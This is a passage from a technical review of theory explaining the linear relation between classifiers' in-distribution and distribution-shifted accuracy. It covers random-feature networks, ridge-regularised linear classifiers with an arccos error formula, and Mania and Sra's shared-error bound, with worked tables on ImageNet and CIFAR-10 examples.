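On in-distribution data, r equals λ, so the average of r/λ is 1. Shifted error is therefore in-distribution error multiplied by the average of r/λ on the shifted data. Models trained on different numbers of examples all lie on one line through the origin, whose slope is this average.

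Tripuraneni and colleagues use two levels of variance to illustrate shifts. In the version below, a third of the directions have training variance λ = 2 and the rest have λ = 0.5. The test variance in each direction is proportional to λ^θ, scaled so that the average stays at 1.

| Test distribution | r where λ = 2 | r where λ = 0.5 | Average of r/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift (θ = 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
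| Hard shift (θ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Easy shift (θ = 2) | 2.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

With d = 100 and σ² = 1, training on 201 examples gives an in-distribution error of 1, and training on 401 gives 0.33. The hard shift raises these errors to 1.5 and 0.5, and the easy shift lowers them to 0.67 and 0.22. The hard shift moves variance into directions whose weights the model has estimated badly, and the easy shift moves it into those estimated accurately.

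### A network with a random first layer

A random-feature model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. The first layer computes p features, where p is the network's width. Each feature is a random weighted sum of the inputs, passed through a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training fits only the p weights of the second layer.

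Training uses ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the weights. Suppose the penalty shrinks towards zero. A network with fewer features (p) than training examples (n) generally can't match every training label. A network with more features than examples is overparameterised, which means that many choices of weights match every label, and ridge regression selects the smallest. The boundary, p = n, is called the interpolation threshold. Test error grows without limit as p approaches this threshold and falls again beyond it.

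Tripuraneni and colleagues derived exact errors in the limit where d, n and p grow to infinity at fixed ratios. In this limit, each nonlinear feature behaves like a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise. A constant ω measures the size of that noise relative to the linear part. It is zero if the features are linear and 1 − 2/π (about 0.36) for ReLU when the inputs have an average variance of 1. The network can learn only the linear part of any relation between inputs and labels, which makes the model solvable but leaves out most of what deep networks do.

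### Why changing the width traces a line

Suppose that the shift leaves the average variance of the inputs unchanged. Above the threshold and without a ridge penalty, the error on any test distribution has the form

error = A + C · (ω + J) · n/(p − n)

C depends only on the training set-up. A and J also depend on the test distribution, but none of the three depends on the width p. With φ = d/n, J is the average over directions of

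r · φ/(φ + xλ)

where x is a positive constant that the training set-up determines. The fraction φ/(φ + xλ) is the share of the true weight in a direction that the networks, on average, fail to learn.

The width appears only in n/(p − n) because, above the threshold, it doesn't change the average prediction over many random networks and training sets. It changes only how much individual networks' predictions vary around that average, and extra features reduce this variation. A network just above the threshold has barely enough features to match the training labels, so its predictions depend heavily on which random features it has.

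The same factor n/(p − n) multiplies a fixed amount in both errors. Eliminating it gives the theorem: shifted error is a constant plus a slope times in-distribution error, with

slope = (ω + J on shifted data) / (ω + J on in-distribution data)

For the two-level example, take ReLU features, two training examples per input dimension and label noise of variance 0.01. J is then 0.203 in-distribution, 0.282 after the hard shift and 0.150 after the easy one, which gives slopes of 1.14 and 0.91. The formulas give these errors:

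| Features per training example | In-distribution error | After the hard shift | After the easy shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.503 | 0.608 | 0.434 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.365 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.130 | 0.182 | 0.095 |
| Unlimited | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.047 |

For comparison, a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 in every column. The slopes are closer to 1 than in ordinary linear regression, partly because the noise term ω is the same on both test distributions. The lines also do not pass through the origin.

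Whether wider networks are more robust depends on how robustness is measured, just as conclusions about accuracy depend on the choice of axes. As width increases down the table, the gap between hard-shift and in-distribution error falls from 0.10 to 0.04, but the ratio of hard-shift to in-distribution error rises from 1.2 to 1.6.

### Hard and easy shifts

The two-level example suggests a general definition. Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift that preserves the average variance hard when r/λ never rises as λ increases, and easy when it never falls. They prove that the slope is at least 1 for every hard shift and at most 1 for every easy one, whatever the nonlinear function. This result offers more than the difficulty models do, because anyone can compute r and λ from unlabelled inputs before testing any model.

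Independent noise in every pixel is an example of a hard shift. It adds the same variance v to every direction, so r/λ becomes 1 + v/λ, which is largest where the training inputs vary least. Rescaling the noisy inputs to restore the average variance doesn't change how the directions rank by this ratio.

Many shifts are neither hard nor easy, because r/λ rises over part of the range and falls over another. The theorem still gives a line for these shifts, but the definition of hard and easy no longer determines whether the line's slope is above 1. Which of two such shifts is harder can also depend on the network. In one example with four levels of variance, Tripuraneni and colleagues found two shifts whose order of difficulty reversed when they changed the width or the nonlinear function.

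The proof that a hard shift raises the error requires the variance of the label noise to be at most ω. With noisier labels, a hard shift may not raise the error, and a network can even have a larger error after an easy shift than after a hard one, although the statement about slopes still holds.

If the average variance changes too, models of different widths still fall on a line, but its slope also depends on how the nonlinear function responds to larger or smaller inputs. Tripuraneni and colleagues consider equal average variances a reasonable assumption because practitioners routinely standardise inputs and many networks contain normalisation layers.

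### Where the line bends

Below the interpolation threshold, the average prediction changes with the width, so A, C and J all change and the argument fails. In the two-level example, increasing the width from 0.1 to 0.2 features per training example lowers the in-distribution error from 0.894 to 0.816, but the hard-shift error only from 1.011 to 0.993. The slope between these points is about 0.23 instead of 1.14. A network with no features predicts zero and has an error of 1 on both distributions, whereas the line would give a shifted error of 1.17.

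Tripuraneni and colleagues compare this bend with the one that Recht and colleagues' plots show at low accuracy, where models approach chance.

A ridge penalty also makes the relationship no longer exactly linear, but the deviations are much smaller. With a small fixed penalty, the overparameterised networks stayed so close to a line that Tripuraneni and colleagues had to plot the deviations separately to make them visible.

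Tuning the penalty separately for each width, as a practitioner would, can disrupt the linear relation more. In their calculations with noisy labels, choosing the penalty that minimises in-distribution error made that error fall steadily as width increased, but for sufficiently hard shifts the error on shifted data rose over part of the range.

Even above the threshold, the theorem covers only networks that differ in width. Changing the number of training examples changes φ and x, and therefore the line. In the two-level example, a network of unlimited width trained on half the training set has an in-distribution error of 0.239 and a hard-shift error of 0.339. A network trained on the full set with about 2.3 features per example has the same in-distribution error but a hard-shift error of 0.307. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, CIFAR-10 networks stayed on the same line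 when the amount of training data changed.

This restriction also resolves the apparent conflict with the Gaussian class model, where the points scattered because the classifiers divided their weights differently between noisy and quiet directions. Networks that differ only in width share the same average prediction, so they hardly differ in this way. The random-feature theorem therefore predicts a line for both pixel noise and fog, and can't explain why Miller and colleagues found a good linear fit for only one of them.

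### The comparison with ImageNet

Tripuraneni and colleagues compared the lines predicted by their theorem with published results for real classifiers on two variants of ImageNet. Classifiers do worse on the first variant, which consists of greyscale images, than on the original images. They do better on the second, Recht and colleagues' set of the most frequently selected images. The slope was above 1 for the greyscale images and below 1 for the frequently selected ones, as the theorem predicts for hard and easy shifts respectively.

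The agreement is weak evidence, because the choice of axes can produce it without any change in covariance. The earlier worked example had a probit slope of 1 but raw slopes above 1, because the shift lowered accuracy. A shift that raises accuracy can instead produce raw slopes below 1. For example, with a probit slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.1, a classifier with 80% in-distribution accuracy would score 82.7% on the easier set, and the raw slope at that point would be 0.91. In addition, Baek and colleagues' fitted slopes on probit axes are below 1 for shifts that clearly lower accuracy, including ImageNetV2.

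The labels "hard" and "easy" also came from the kind of image, not from measuring r and λ. A stronger test would compute these variances for several shifts, predict each slope and compare it with the slope observed across networks of different widths.

A line in squared error doesn't imply a line in accuracy on any particular scale. A model that predicts exactly half of the correct value for every input always gets the sign right, so it would have 100% accuracy in a two-class task that depends only on the sign. Its squared error would still be a quarter of the error from always predicting zero. Other theorists have since derived exact curves for the classification error of ridge-regularised linear models, and similar lines for the disagreement between random-feature models.

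Tripuraneni and colleagues conclude that the linear trend probably comes from high dimensionality rather than anything specific to deep learning. Their theorem shows that high dimensionality and random features are enough to produce a line in one narrow family of models. The lines for trained image classifiers may have a different cause, since those networks learn their features, usually train with a different loss, and differ from one another in much more than width.

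### Evidence from real images and later theory

*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that hard and easy covariance shifts exist in image data. It studies linear models that match every training label with the smallest possible weights. Its bounds hold for finite training sets, so n and d need not grow at the same rate. In the directions with the most training variance, the contribution of label noise to the shifted error again depends on r/λ. In the many remaining directions, it also depends on how overparameterised the model is.

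Mallinar and colleagues tested linear models on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Blur could raise accuracy above its in-distribution level, while noise lowered it. Both effects would be expected from the ratio r/λ, because blur removes the fine detail, where photographs vary least, and noise adds variance there. Fully connected neural networks behaved similarly when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. These experiments support the predicted direction of the change in error but don't test the slope of a line.

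Extensions of the exact theory suggest that the line depends on what varies between models. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for linear random features partway through training. It decomposes the error over training time into frequencies. For each pair of frequencies, the shifted error is a multiple of the in-distribution error plus a remainder. Both the multiple and the remainder vary with frequency, so the formula does not explain in general why a network's successive stages of training would lie on an exact line. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, however, networks saved during training on CIFAR-10 lay almost perfectly on a line.

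In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved that an overparameterised random-feature model makes nearly the same predictions as a linear model with a ridge penalty whose size depends on the degree of overparameterisation. Earlier proofs had shown only that the two kinds of model have matching training and test errors.

The benefit of width may not extend beyond covariate shift. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) studies random-feature models for forecasting financial returns, where the rule linking inputs to labels itself changes over time. It measures a model's error relative to the error of always predicting zero. When the signal is weaker in the test period than in training, the change in this relative error grows with the number of features. Under a covariate shift with equal average variances, by contrast, adding features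 above the threshold narrows the gap between hard-shift and in-distribution error.

Language models are a closer empirical counterpart to the theorem than image classifiers, because researchers often compare language models' losses directly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the curve linking losses on two datasets is generally a shifted power law: once a constant is subtracted from each loss, one is proportional to a power of the other. The random-feature line is the special case in which that power is 1. The same form fitted datasets on which the language models never reached high accuracy, so losses can be regularly related even where accuracy is not very informative.

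## Ridge-regularised linear models and the exact curve for classification error

The random-feature theorem gives a linear relation for squared error, and only among networks that differ in width. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) proves a relation for classification error. It holds among linear classifiers that differ in training loss, penalty strength, number of training examples or amount of label noise.

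The inputs come from a single Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Each input x has a true score xᵀβ\*, where β\* is a vector of true weights, and the sign of that score is the correct label. Some training labels may be wrong at random. The classifier's weights β̂ minimise a convex loss, such as the squared or logistic loss, plus a ridge penalty. The shift changes the covariance of the inputs but not β\*, so it is a covariate shift.

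### The truth plus random noise

Suppose first that the training inputs vary equally in every direction in which they vary at all. When the number of examples and the input dimension are both large, the learned weights in those directions behave like

β̂ = a · β\* + c · g

where g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The number a measures how much of the truth the classifier has learned, and c measures the size of the noise. In directions that the training inputs never enter, the ridge penalty sets the weights to zero.

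This form follows from symmetry. The inputs are spread evenly and the ridge penalty is the same in every direction, so β\* is the only special direction in the problem, and the part of β̂ that doesn't lie along β\* must point in a random direction. The loss, the penalty strength, the sample size and the label noise can change only a and c. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel take the exact statement from *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021), which derives equations for the limiting values of such quantities. Loureiro and colleagues found that their formula also predicted the error of ridge regression at telling even from odd digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although real data aren't Gaussian.

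### Classification error as an angle

For simplicity, we scale the true weights to have mean square 1. On in-distribution data, the learned score is then *a* times the true score plus independent noise of relative size *c*. The error follows in three steps.

1. Plot each input as a point in the plane, with its true score on the horizontal axis and its noise score, xᵀg, on the vertical. In suitable units, the points form a round Gaussian cloud.
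2. The true label changes at the vertical axis. The predicted label changes at a tilted line, which makes an angle θ with the vertical axis. The cosine of θ is the correlation between the true and learned scores, and its tangent is c/a.
3. The two labels disagree in two opposite wedges, each of angle θ. Because the cloud is round, the share of points in the wedges is 2θ out of a full turn of 2π.

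The classification error is therefore

R = arccos(correlation) / π

A correlation of 0.951 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees and an error of 10%. A correlation of zero corresponds to an angle of 90 degrees and an error of 50%, which is chance level. The same formula appears in recent theory such as *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026), which analyses training on the hardest examples.

Now let R_P be the in-distribution error and R_Q the shifted error. Step 2 gives tan(πR_P) = c/a. Suppose that the shift multiplies the variance of the true score by γ and the variance of the noise score by κ. (This γ is unrelated to the widening factor in the Gaussian class model.) The ratio of noise to signal grows by a factor of √(κ/γ), so

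tan(πR_Q) = √(κ/γ) · tan(πR_P)

or, after taking logarithms,

log tan(πR_Q) = log tan(πR_P) + ½ log(κ/γ)

The relation no longer contains the ratio c/a, just as skill was eliminated in the difficulty models. Two classifiers with the same in-distribution error must therefore have the same error on the shifted data, even if one was trained with squared loss on clean labels and the other with logistic loss on noisy labels.

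### Badly learned directions and unseen directions

Both κ and γ are averages of the shifted variance over the directions seen in training. κ is a plain average, because the noise in the learned weights is spread evenly, while γ is weighted by the square of each direction's true weight. In directions with small true weights, noise makes up most of the learned weight. If the shift increases the variance mainly in those directions, κ/γ exceeds 1 and the error rises, but if it does so mainly where the true weights are large, κ/γ is below 1 and the error falls. LeJeune and colleagues call a shift task-dependent when κ and γ differ.

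For example, suppose the true rule uses only half of the directions. If the shifted inputs have nine times as much variance in the unused half as in the used half, κ/γ is 5, and a classifier with 10% in-distribution error has 20% shifted error. If the used half has nine times as much variance instead, κ/γ is 0.56 and the shifted error is 7.6%. Enlarging all inputs equally multiplies κ and γ by the same factor, so the shifted error stays the same.

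Shifted inputs may also vary in directions that the training inputs never entered. A third number, μ, is the variance of the true score on shifted data divided by the part of it that comes from directions seen in training. It equals 1 if the unseen directions contribute nothing. The general relation is

sec²(πR_Q) = (κμ/γ) · (sec²(πR_P) − 1) + μ

where sec is 1 divided by the cosine. Setting μ = 1 gives back the log-tangent formula, since sec² − 1 = tan². If μ is larger, even a classifier with no in-distribution error makes mistakes on shifted data, because it has zero weight on features that now matter. The table shows both effects, with μ = 1.14 when an eighth of the true score's variance comes from unseen directions.

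| In-distribution error | κ/γ = 5, μ = 1 | κ/γ = 1, μ = 1.14 | κ/γ = 5, μ = 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| 5% | 10.8% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 15.1% | 22.7% |
| 20% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 33.7% |
| 40% | 45.4% | 40.7% | 45.7% |

LeJeune and colleagues simulated the case in the last column with 1,000 training examples in 800 dimensions. They trained ridge and logistic regressions on labels that were correct 80% of the time, and ridge regressions on noiseless scores, varying the penalty in each. All three groups lay close to the predicted curve. Within a single run, shifted error sometimes rose slightly while in-distribution error fell, because the theorem is exact only in the limit of infinite dimension.

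### The log-tangent scale and the probit

When μ = 1, the curve on log-tangent axes is a line with slope exactly 1, and the shift can change only its intercept. LeJeune and colleagues call this scale "strikingly similar" to the probit that Miller and colleagues used, because ½Φ(u/√2) and arctan(eᵘ)/π, they state, never differ by more than 0.01. The second function converts a log-tangent value u back into an error rate R. Inverting the first gives u = √2 · Φ⁻¹(2R), so the log-tangent scale closely matches the probit of twice the error, not of the error itself.

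Doubling the error adjusts for guessing, because a guessing classifier has 50% error in a two-class task. Twice the error therefore runs from 0% for a perfect classifier to 100% for a guessing one. Apart from its sign and a constant factor, Φ⁻¹(2R) is the probit of accuracy after item response theory's correction for guessing. The normal curve matches the log-tangent scale less closely for very accurate classifiers. At u = −3, the log-tangent scale gives an error of 1.6% and the normal curve gives 0.8%.

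On ordinary probit axes, the predicted curve is nearly straight only for fairly accurate classifiers. The table compares the curve for κ/γ = 5 with the invented probit line used earlier, which has slope 1 and intercept −0.4.

| In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy, log-tangent formula | Shifted accuracy, probit line |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54.6% | 44.2% |
| 80% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| 90% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
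| 95% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 99% | 97.8% | 97.3% |

From 80% upwards, the probit line and the log-tangent curve differ by at most about one percentage point. At lower accuracies, the probit line falls below 50%, which is worse than guessing, while the log-tangent curve bends towards the point where both accuracies are at chance. The theorem thus produces the bend required to keep any two-class line with a negative intercept from falling below chance. The line from the Gaussian class theorem also passes through chance, but with a zero intercept and a slope that depends on the shift.

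The bend flattens the fitted line when a collection includes many weak classifiers, as the guessing floor does in the difficulty models. For κ/γ = 5, the average probit slope is 0.97 between in-distribution accuracies of 80% and 95%, but 0.80 between 60% and 95%.

LeJeune and colleagues infer that rebuilding a test set may introduce no unseen directions, so that μ is close to 1 and only κ/γ changes. The published plots fit this, because a μ well above 1 would make shifted accuracy level off among the best models. A proper test would check whether the slope on log-tangent axes is 1 in a two-class task where the points fall close to a line, but none of Baek and colleagues' clear lines comes from a two-class task.

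### Why squared error needs a stricter condition

Classification depends only on the ratio c/a, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any score. Squared error depends on a and c separately. With the same scaling as before, and leaving out a common factor,

- in-distribution squared error = (1 − a)² + c²
- shifted squared error = γ(1 − a)² + κc² + γ(μ − 1)

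The term (1 − a)² comes from shrinking the true weights, and c² comes from noise. If κ = γ, the shift multiplies both terms by γ, so the two errors lie exactly on a line with slope γ. Otherwise, no single curve relates them. For example, when γ = 1, κ = 5 and μ = 1, a model with a = 1 and c² = 0.1 has an in-distribution error of 0.1 and a shifted error of 0.5. A model with a = 0.68 and no noise has almost the same in-distribution error, but its shifted error is only about 0.1.

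Later work on squared error supports this distinction. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) studied which penalty minimises each error. With evenly spread training inputs, the best in-distribution penalty is positive. But for overparameterised models, the best penalty on shifted data can be negative if the shifted inputs vary most where the true weights are large. A negative penalty enlarges the weights, which helps here because γ exceeds κ and shrinkage therefore does more damage than noise. A penalty that lowers one error can then raise the other. The bounds of Mallinar and colleagues, which allow uneven training covariance, also have separate terms for shrinkage and noise, and the two terms depend differently on the shifted variances.

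Squared errors of real networks on two datasets can still be approximately linearly related. LeJeune and colleagues found this for 13 object detectors trained on COCO, a large photograph collection. They compared the detectors' squared errors in placing boxes around people on COCO and on VOC 2012, another photograph collection. In one detector, YOLOv5, the 100 feature directions with the most variance accounted for about 96% of the variance on each dataset, and the two sets of directions overlapped heavily (a similarity of 0.855, where 1 is perfect overlap). This overlap is consistent with a shift that has few unseen directions, but it doesn't test whether κ equals γ.

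### Where the relation breaks down

The symmetry argument fails when the training inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The learned weights then depend on a third number, b, which controls how strongly the classifier shrinks its weights in low-variance directions. A single curve still exists if two equations hold for every value of b. They hold when the shift only rescales the covariance, but not in general.

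The two-level hard shift from the random-feature section shows the effect. In that shift, a third of the directions have training variance 2, the rest have 0.5, and all have variance 1 after the shift. If the true weights are equally large on average in both groups, then of two classifiers with 15% in-distribution error, the one trained without a penalty would have 17.8% error on the shifted data, and the one trained with a very strong penalty would have 20.4%. Since features of real images vary unevenly, this may be the most serious restriction in practice.

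Other penalties also break the symmetry. An ℓ₁ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, depends on the choice of coordinate axes and shrinks small weights to exactly zero, so the error in a learned weight varies with the size of the true one. LeJeune and colleagues show that the relation still holds for such penalties if κ = γ, but they don't expect it to hold for task-dependent shifts.

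The theorem covers models trained with the logistic or hinge loss, but it doesn't apply to plots of those losses in place of classification error. Both losses depend on the size of the scores. In a simulation with μ = 1.2 and κ = γ, LeJeune and colleagues held the noise c fixed and varied a. Classification error followed a rising curve, but neither loss did. As a grows, the in-distribution loss falls towards zero because almost every answer is right with a large score. On shifted data, the unseen directions keep the error above 13%, and larger scores increase the loss from those mistakes, so the total loss eventually rises. LeJeune and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to compare models by classification error when choosing one for shifted data.

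However, the power laws that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found between language models' losses, which are of a similar kind, fitted less well only for some models with high loss, typically early in training. This regularity doesn't contradict the counterexample, in which the size of the scores varied freely while the noise stayed fixed, because models that all minimise the same loss on similar data probably don't vary in that way.

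### From MNIST to Swedish church records

The theorem also assumes that all classifiers use the same features. Deep networks learn their own, so each architecture should have its own κ/γ and μ, and its own curve. To check this, LeJeune and colleagues trained seven convolutional networks to separate even from odd digits in MNIST and tested them on ARDIS, a dataset of digits from 15,000 Swedish church records handwritten by priests in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Italics and embellishments are more common in ARDIS than in MNIST, and the team suggests that this enlarges some features relative to others. They expected κ/γ to be above 1 because the shift is from an easy task to a harder one.

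LeJeune, Liu and Heckel tested each network when its accuracy on MNIST validation images first reached 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and again after 20 passes through the training data. They averaged the results over eight training runs, then chose κ/γ and μ for each architecture to fit its points. The architectures followed different curves, and the formula fitted all of them well except ResNet-50. Several networks became less accurate on ARDIS at around 90% MNIST accuracy, and ResNet-50 had the largest dip. The theorem's curves always rise, so they can't reproduce a dip. The researchers attribute the dips to changes in the networks' features during training.

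The good fits are weak evidence for the formula. Each curve has two adjustable parameters and is fitted to only six points, one of which is near chance, where every curve in this family has to pass anyway. The architectures also follow separate curves, whereas Miller and colleagues found a single line on CIFAR-10. To produce that line, κ/γ and μ would have to be nearly equal across architectures, and neither the theorem nor the Gaussian class model explains why they would be.

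## Shared errors among classifiers as an explanation

In the Gaussian, random-feature and ridge models, the line follows from an assumed distribution of inputs. Mania and Sra instead assume nothing about the form of the inputs or the design of the classifiers. They start from the observation that image classifiers tend to be right and wrong on the same images. They prove that the accuracies of such classifiers must lie near a line on raw axes, unless the shift is large in a sense they define.

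### How often classifiers are right or wrong together

The observation that classifiers share errors comes from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, in which Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) asked why years of testing on the same images had inflated scores so little. They define the similarity of two models as the share of examples on which both are right or both are wrong. If two models with accuracies μ₁ and μ₂ made independent errors, their similarity would be μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂). For the 2,145 pairs among 66 of Recht and colleagues' ImageNet models, this formula gives an average of 0.62, but the measured average was 0.85.

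The models averaged 75.6% accuracy. If two models of that accuracy have a similarity of 0.85, each misses about 69% of the images the other misses, compared with 24% if their errors were independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%.

Mania and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. Twenty networks drawn at random from an automated search over architectures had an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average similarity of 97.5%, whereas independent errors would give a similarity of 93.8%.

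### Dominance probability and ordered models

Similarity is an awkward quantity to build a proof on, because two models of unequal accuracy must differ on some examples. Mania and Sra use the dominance probability instead, which is the probability that the less accurate of two models is right on an example that the more accurate one gets wrong. The two quantities are related by

similarity = 1 − (difference in accuracy) − 2 · (dominance probability)

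For models with accuracies of 0.7 and 0.8, independent errors would give a dominance probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the models instead have a similarity of 0.85, the dominance probability is only 0.025.

A set of models is ordered if every dominance probability in it is zero. Each model then gets right every example that a less accurate model gets right, and some others. This puts the examples in a single order of difficulty, as the difficulty models do, but without assuming how difficulty is distributed or how success depends on it.

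### When two distributions count as close

Take any three models and record which of them are right on an example. There are eight possible outcomes. Mania and Sra ignore the two in which all three models are right or all three are wrong, because a change in the probability of either moves all three points up or down by the same amount. For each of the other six outcomes, let P be its probability in-distribution and Q its probability on the shifted data. The distributions are (δ₁, δ₂, ν₁, ν₂)-close if, for every three models in the collection,

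(1 − δ₁) · P − ν₁ ≤ Q ≤ (1 + δ₂) · P + ν₂

The δ terms allow proportional changes and the ν terms allow small absolute ones. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the measured values are (0.31, 0.38, 0.005, 0.008). An outcome that covers 10% of the ImageNet images may therefore cover between 6.4% and 14.6% of the ImageNetV2 images.

This is a much weaker requirement than the usual statistical notion of closeness, which limits how much the probability of any event can change. The images may look quite different after the shift, as long as these outcomes occur about as often as before.

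### The bound for three ordered models

Let three ordered models have in-distribution accuracies μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ μ₃. Then a = μ₂ − μ₁ is the probability that only models 2 and 3 are right, and b = μ₃ − μ₂ is the probability that only model 3 is right. On the shifted data, these probabilities become a′ and b′. Suppose first that the models are still ordered there.

1. Shifted accuracy rises by a′ from model 1 to model 2, and by b′ from model 2 to model 3.
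2. The straight line through models 1 and 3 rises by a′ + b′ over a horizontal distance of a + b. By the time it reaches μ₂, it has risen by (a′ + b′) · a/(a + b).
3. Model 2 has risen by a′. Subtracting gives its height above the line:

ab/(a + b) · (a′/a − b′/b)

The ratios a′/a and b′/b are the factors by which the shift multiplies the two outcomes. If the factors are equal, the three points lie exactly on a line whose slope is that factor. If the ν terms are zero, both factors lie between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂, so they differ by at most δ₁ + δ₂.

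Two corrections complete the proof. The absolute allowances on a′ and b′ add at most the larger of ν₁ and ν₂. The models may also cease to be ordered after the shift, because four outcomes that had probability zero, such as "only model 1 is right", may now have a probability of up to ν₂ each. Two of the four push model 2 above the line and two push it below, so they partly cancel. Together they add at most (1 + w) · ν₂, where w is the larger of a/(a + b) and b/(a + b). The result is

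distance from the line ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂) · ab/(a + b) + max(ν₁, ν₂) + (1 + w) · ν₂

For accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, a and b are both 0.1. With the ImageNetV2 values, the three terms are

- unequal factors: 0.69 × 0.05 = 0.0345
- absolute allowances: 0.008
- loss of the ordering: 1.5 × 0.008 = 0.012

The middle model therefore lies at most about 5.5 percentage points from the line through the other two. Moving the line halfway towards the middle model puts all three models within 2.7 points of the line.

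### Why both assumptions are necessary for the proof

Mania and Sra give a counterexample for each assumption on its own, again with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

In their example without closeness, the models are ordered on both distributions. The shift raises the probability that only models 2 and 3 are right from 0.1 to 0.4, and lowers the probability that only model 3 is right from 0.1 to zero. The shifted accuracies are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, which puts the middle model 0.2 above the line through the other two. As in the difficulty models, a single order of difficulty guarantees that the curve rises but not that it is straight.

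In their example without the ordering, the distributions are as close as ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models make independent errors in-distribution.

| Models that are right | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| 1 and 2 | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| 1 and 3 | 14.4% | 20.0% |
| 2 and 3 | 22.4% | 15.0% |
| Only 1 | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| Only 2 | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Only 3 | 9.6% | 14.0% |
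| None | 2.4% | 3.0% |

Every change is modest, but the shift makes examples that favour model 2 rarer and examples that favour the other models more common. The models' accuracies on the shifted data are 0.646, 0.573 and 0.826. Model 2 falls from second place to last and lies 0.163 below the line, about three times the limit for ordered models. In an ordered set, a shift can't single out model 2 in this way, because model 3 is right wherever model 2 is.

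### Measurements on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Real models are only approximately ordered. Among the 66 ImageNet models, every dominance probability was below 0.09 and 76% were below 0.05. Pairs that differed more in accuracy had smaller dominance probabilities. Mania and Sra searched numerically for the worst case with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and dominance probabilities of up to 0.05. The greatest distance from the line rose from 0.055 to 0.084. Moving the line halfway reduced it to 0.042.

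The closeness values come from the 274,560 outcomes that groups of three of these models define. The values (0.31, 0.38, 0.005, 0.008) cover all of these outcomes, and (0, 0.25, 0.005, 0.005) cover 95% of them.

Mania and Sra also prove a bound for a whole ordered collection. Some line passes within

(25/64) · (range of accuracies) · (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 + 3 · max(ν₁, ν₂)

of every model. The ImageNet models range from 21% to 83% accuracy, so this limit is about 10.8 points. The largest deviation from the fitted raw line was 4.4 points, and from the fitted probit line only 1 point. The bound is thus too loose to account for how straight the measured relation is. The values that cover 95% of the outcomes would bring the limit down to 4.5 points, but the theorem doesn't permit leaving out the other 5%.

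The conditions fit CIFAR-10.1 less well. For 30 models, closeness required δ₂ = 1.7 and ν₂ = 0.02, with δ₁ = 0 and ν₁ = 0.005. Models with accuracies of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 could then deviate by more than 9 points, although the fitted line rises by only about 17 points over that range. Mania and Sra point out that only outcomes with an in-distribution probability of at most 3% require a δ₂ this large. For more common outcomes, δ₂ = 0.8 and ν₂ = 0.01 are enough, with a few exceptions.

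One problem is that the definition compares each factor with 1. The raw CIFAR-10 line has a slope of 1.69, so the outcomes that separate better models from worse ones must become about 69% more likely on average. If a shift multiplied all their probabilities by exactly 1.69, the line would be perfect, but the definition would still count the shift as large. A linear trend requires the factors to be nearly equal to one another, whatever their size.

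The dominance probabilities on CIFAR-10 were all below 0.08, and most were 0.04 or lower, but this is weak evidence that the models share errors. A dominance probability can't exceed the better model's error rate, and models with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 would have a dominance probability of only 0.045 even if their errors were independent. The ImageNet figures are better evidence, since models with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.78 would have a dominance probability of 0.15 if their errors were independent.

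### Why a probit line might fit best

The theorem concerns accuracies plotted on raw axes, where the ImageNet points follow a slight curve. Mania and Sra suggest that this curve, and therefore the good linear fit on probit axes, could arise because the models are near the bound's lower limit.

The main term of the bound, (δ₁ + δ₂) · ab/(a + b), is zero at the two end models and largest halfway between them, so the lower limit curves below the straight line that joins them. A probit line drawn on raw axes has much the same shape. The table compares the two, using the ImageNetV2 probit line from Baek and colleagues and end models at 21% and 83%. The limit uses δ₁ + δ₂ = 0.25, which covers 95% of the outcomes, and leaves out the small ν terms.

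| In-distribution accuracy | Straight line between the end models | Lower limit | Probit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22.6% | 20.7% | 21.0% |
| 40% | 32.0% | 28.7% | 29.2% |
| 50% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 37.9% |
| 60% | 50.8% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| 70% | 60.2% | 57.6% | 57.4% |
| 80% | 69.5% | 68.8% | 68.7% |

The limit and the probit line never differ by more than half a point. But the limit applies to each model separately, and the models can't all reach it at once. If one model in the middle of an ordered set is exactly at the limit, the outcomes below that model must all have changed by the smallest permitted factor, and those above it by the largest. Every other model then lies on one of two straight segments, which form the two-piece line that fits the ImageNet accuracies almost as well as the probit line does.

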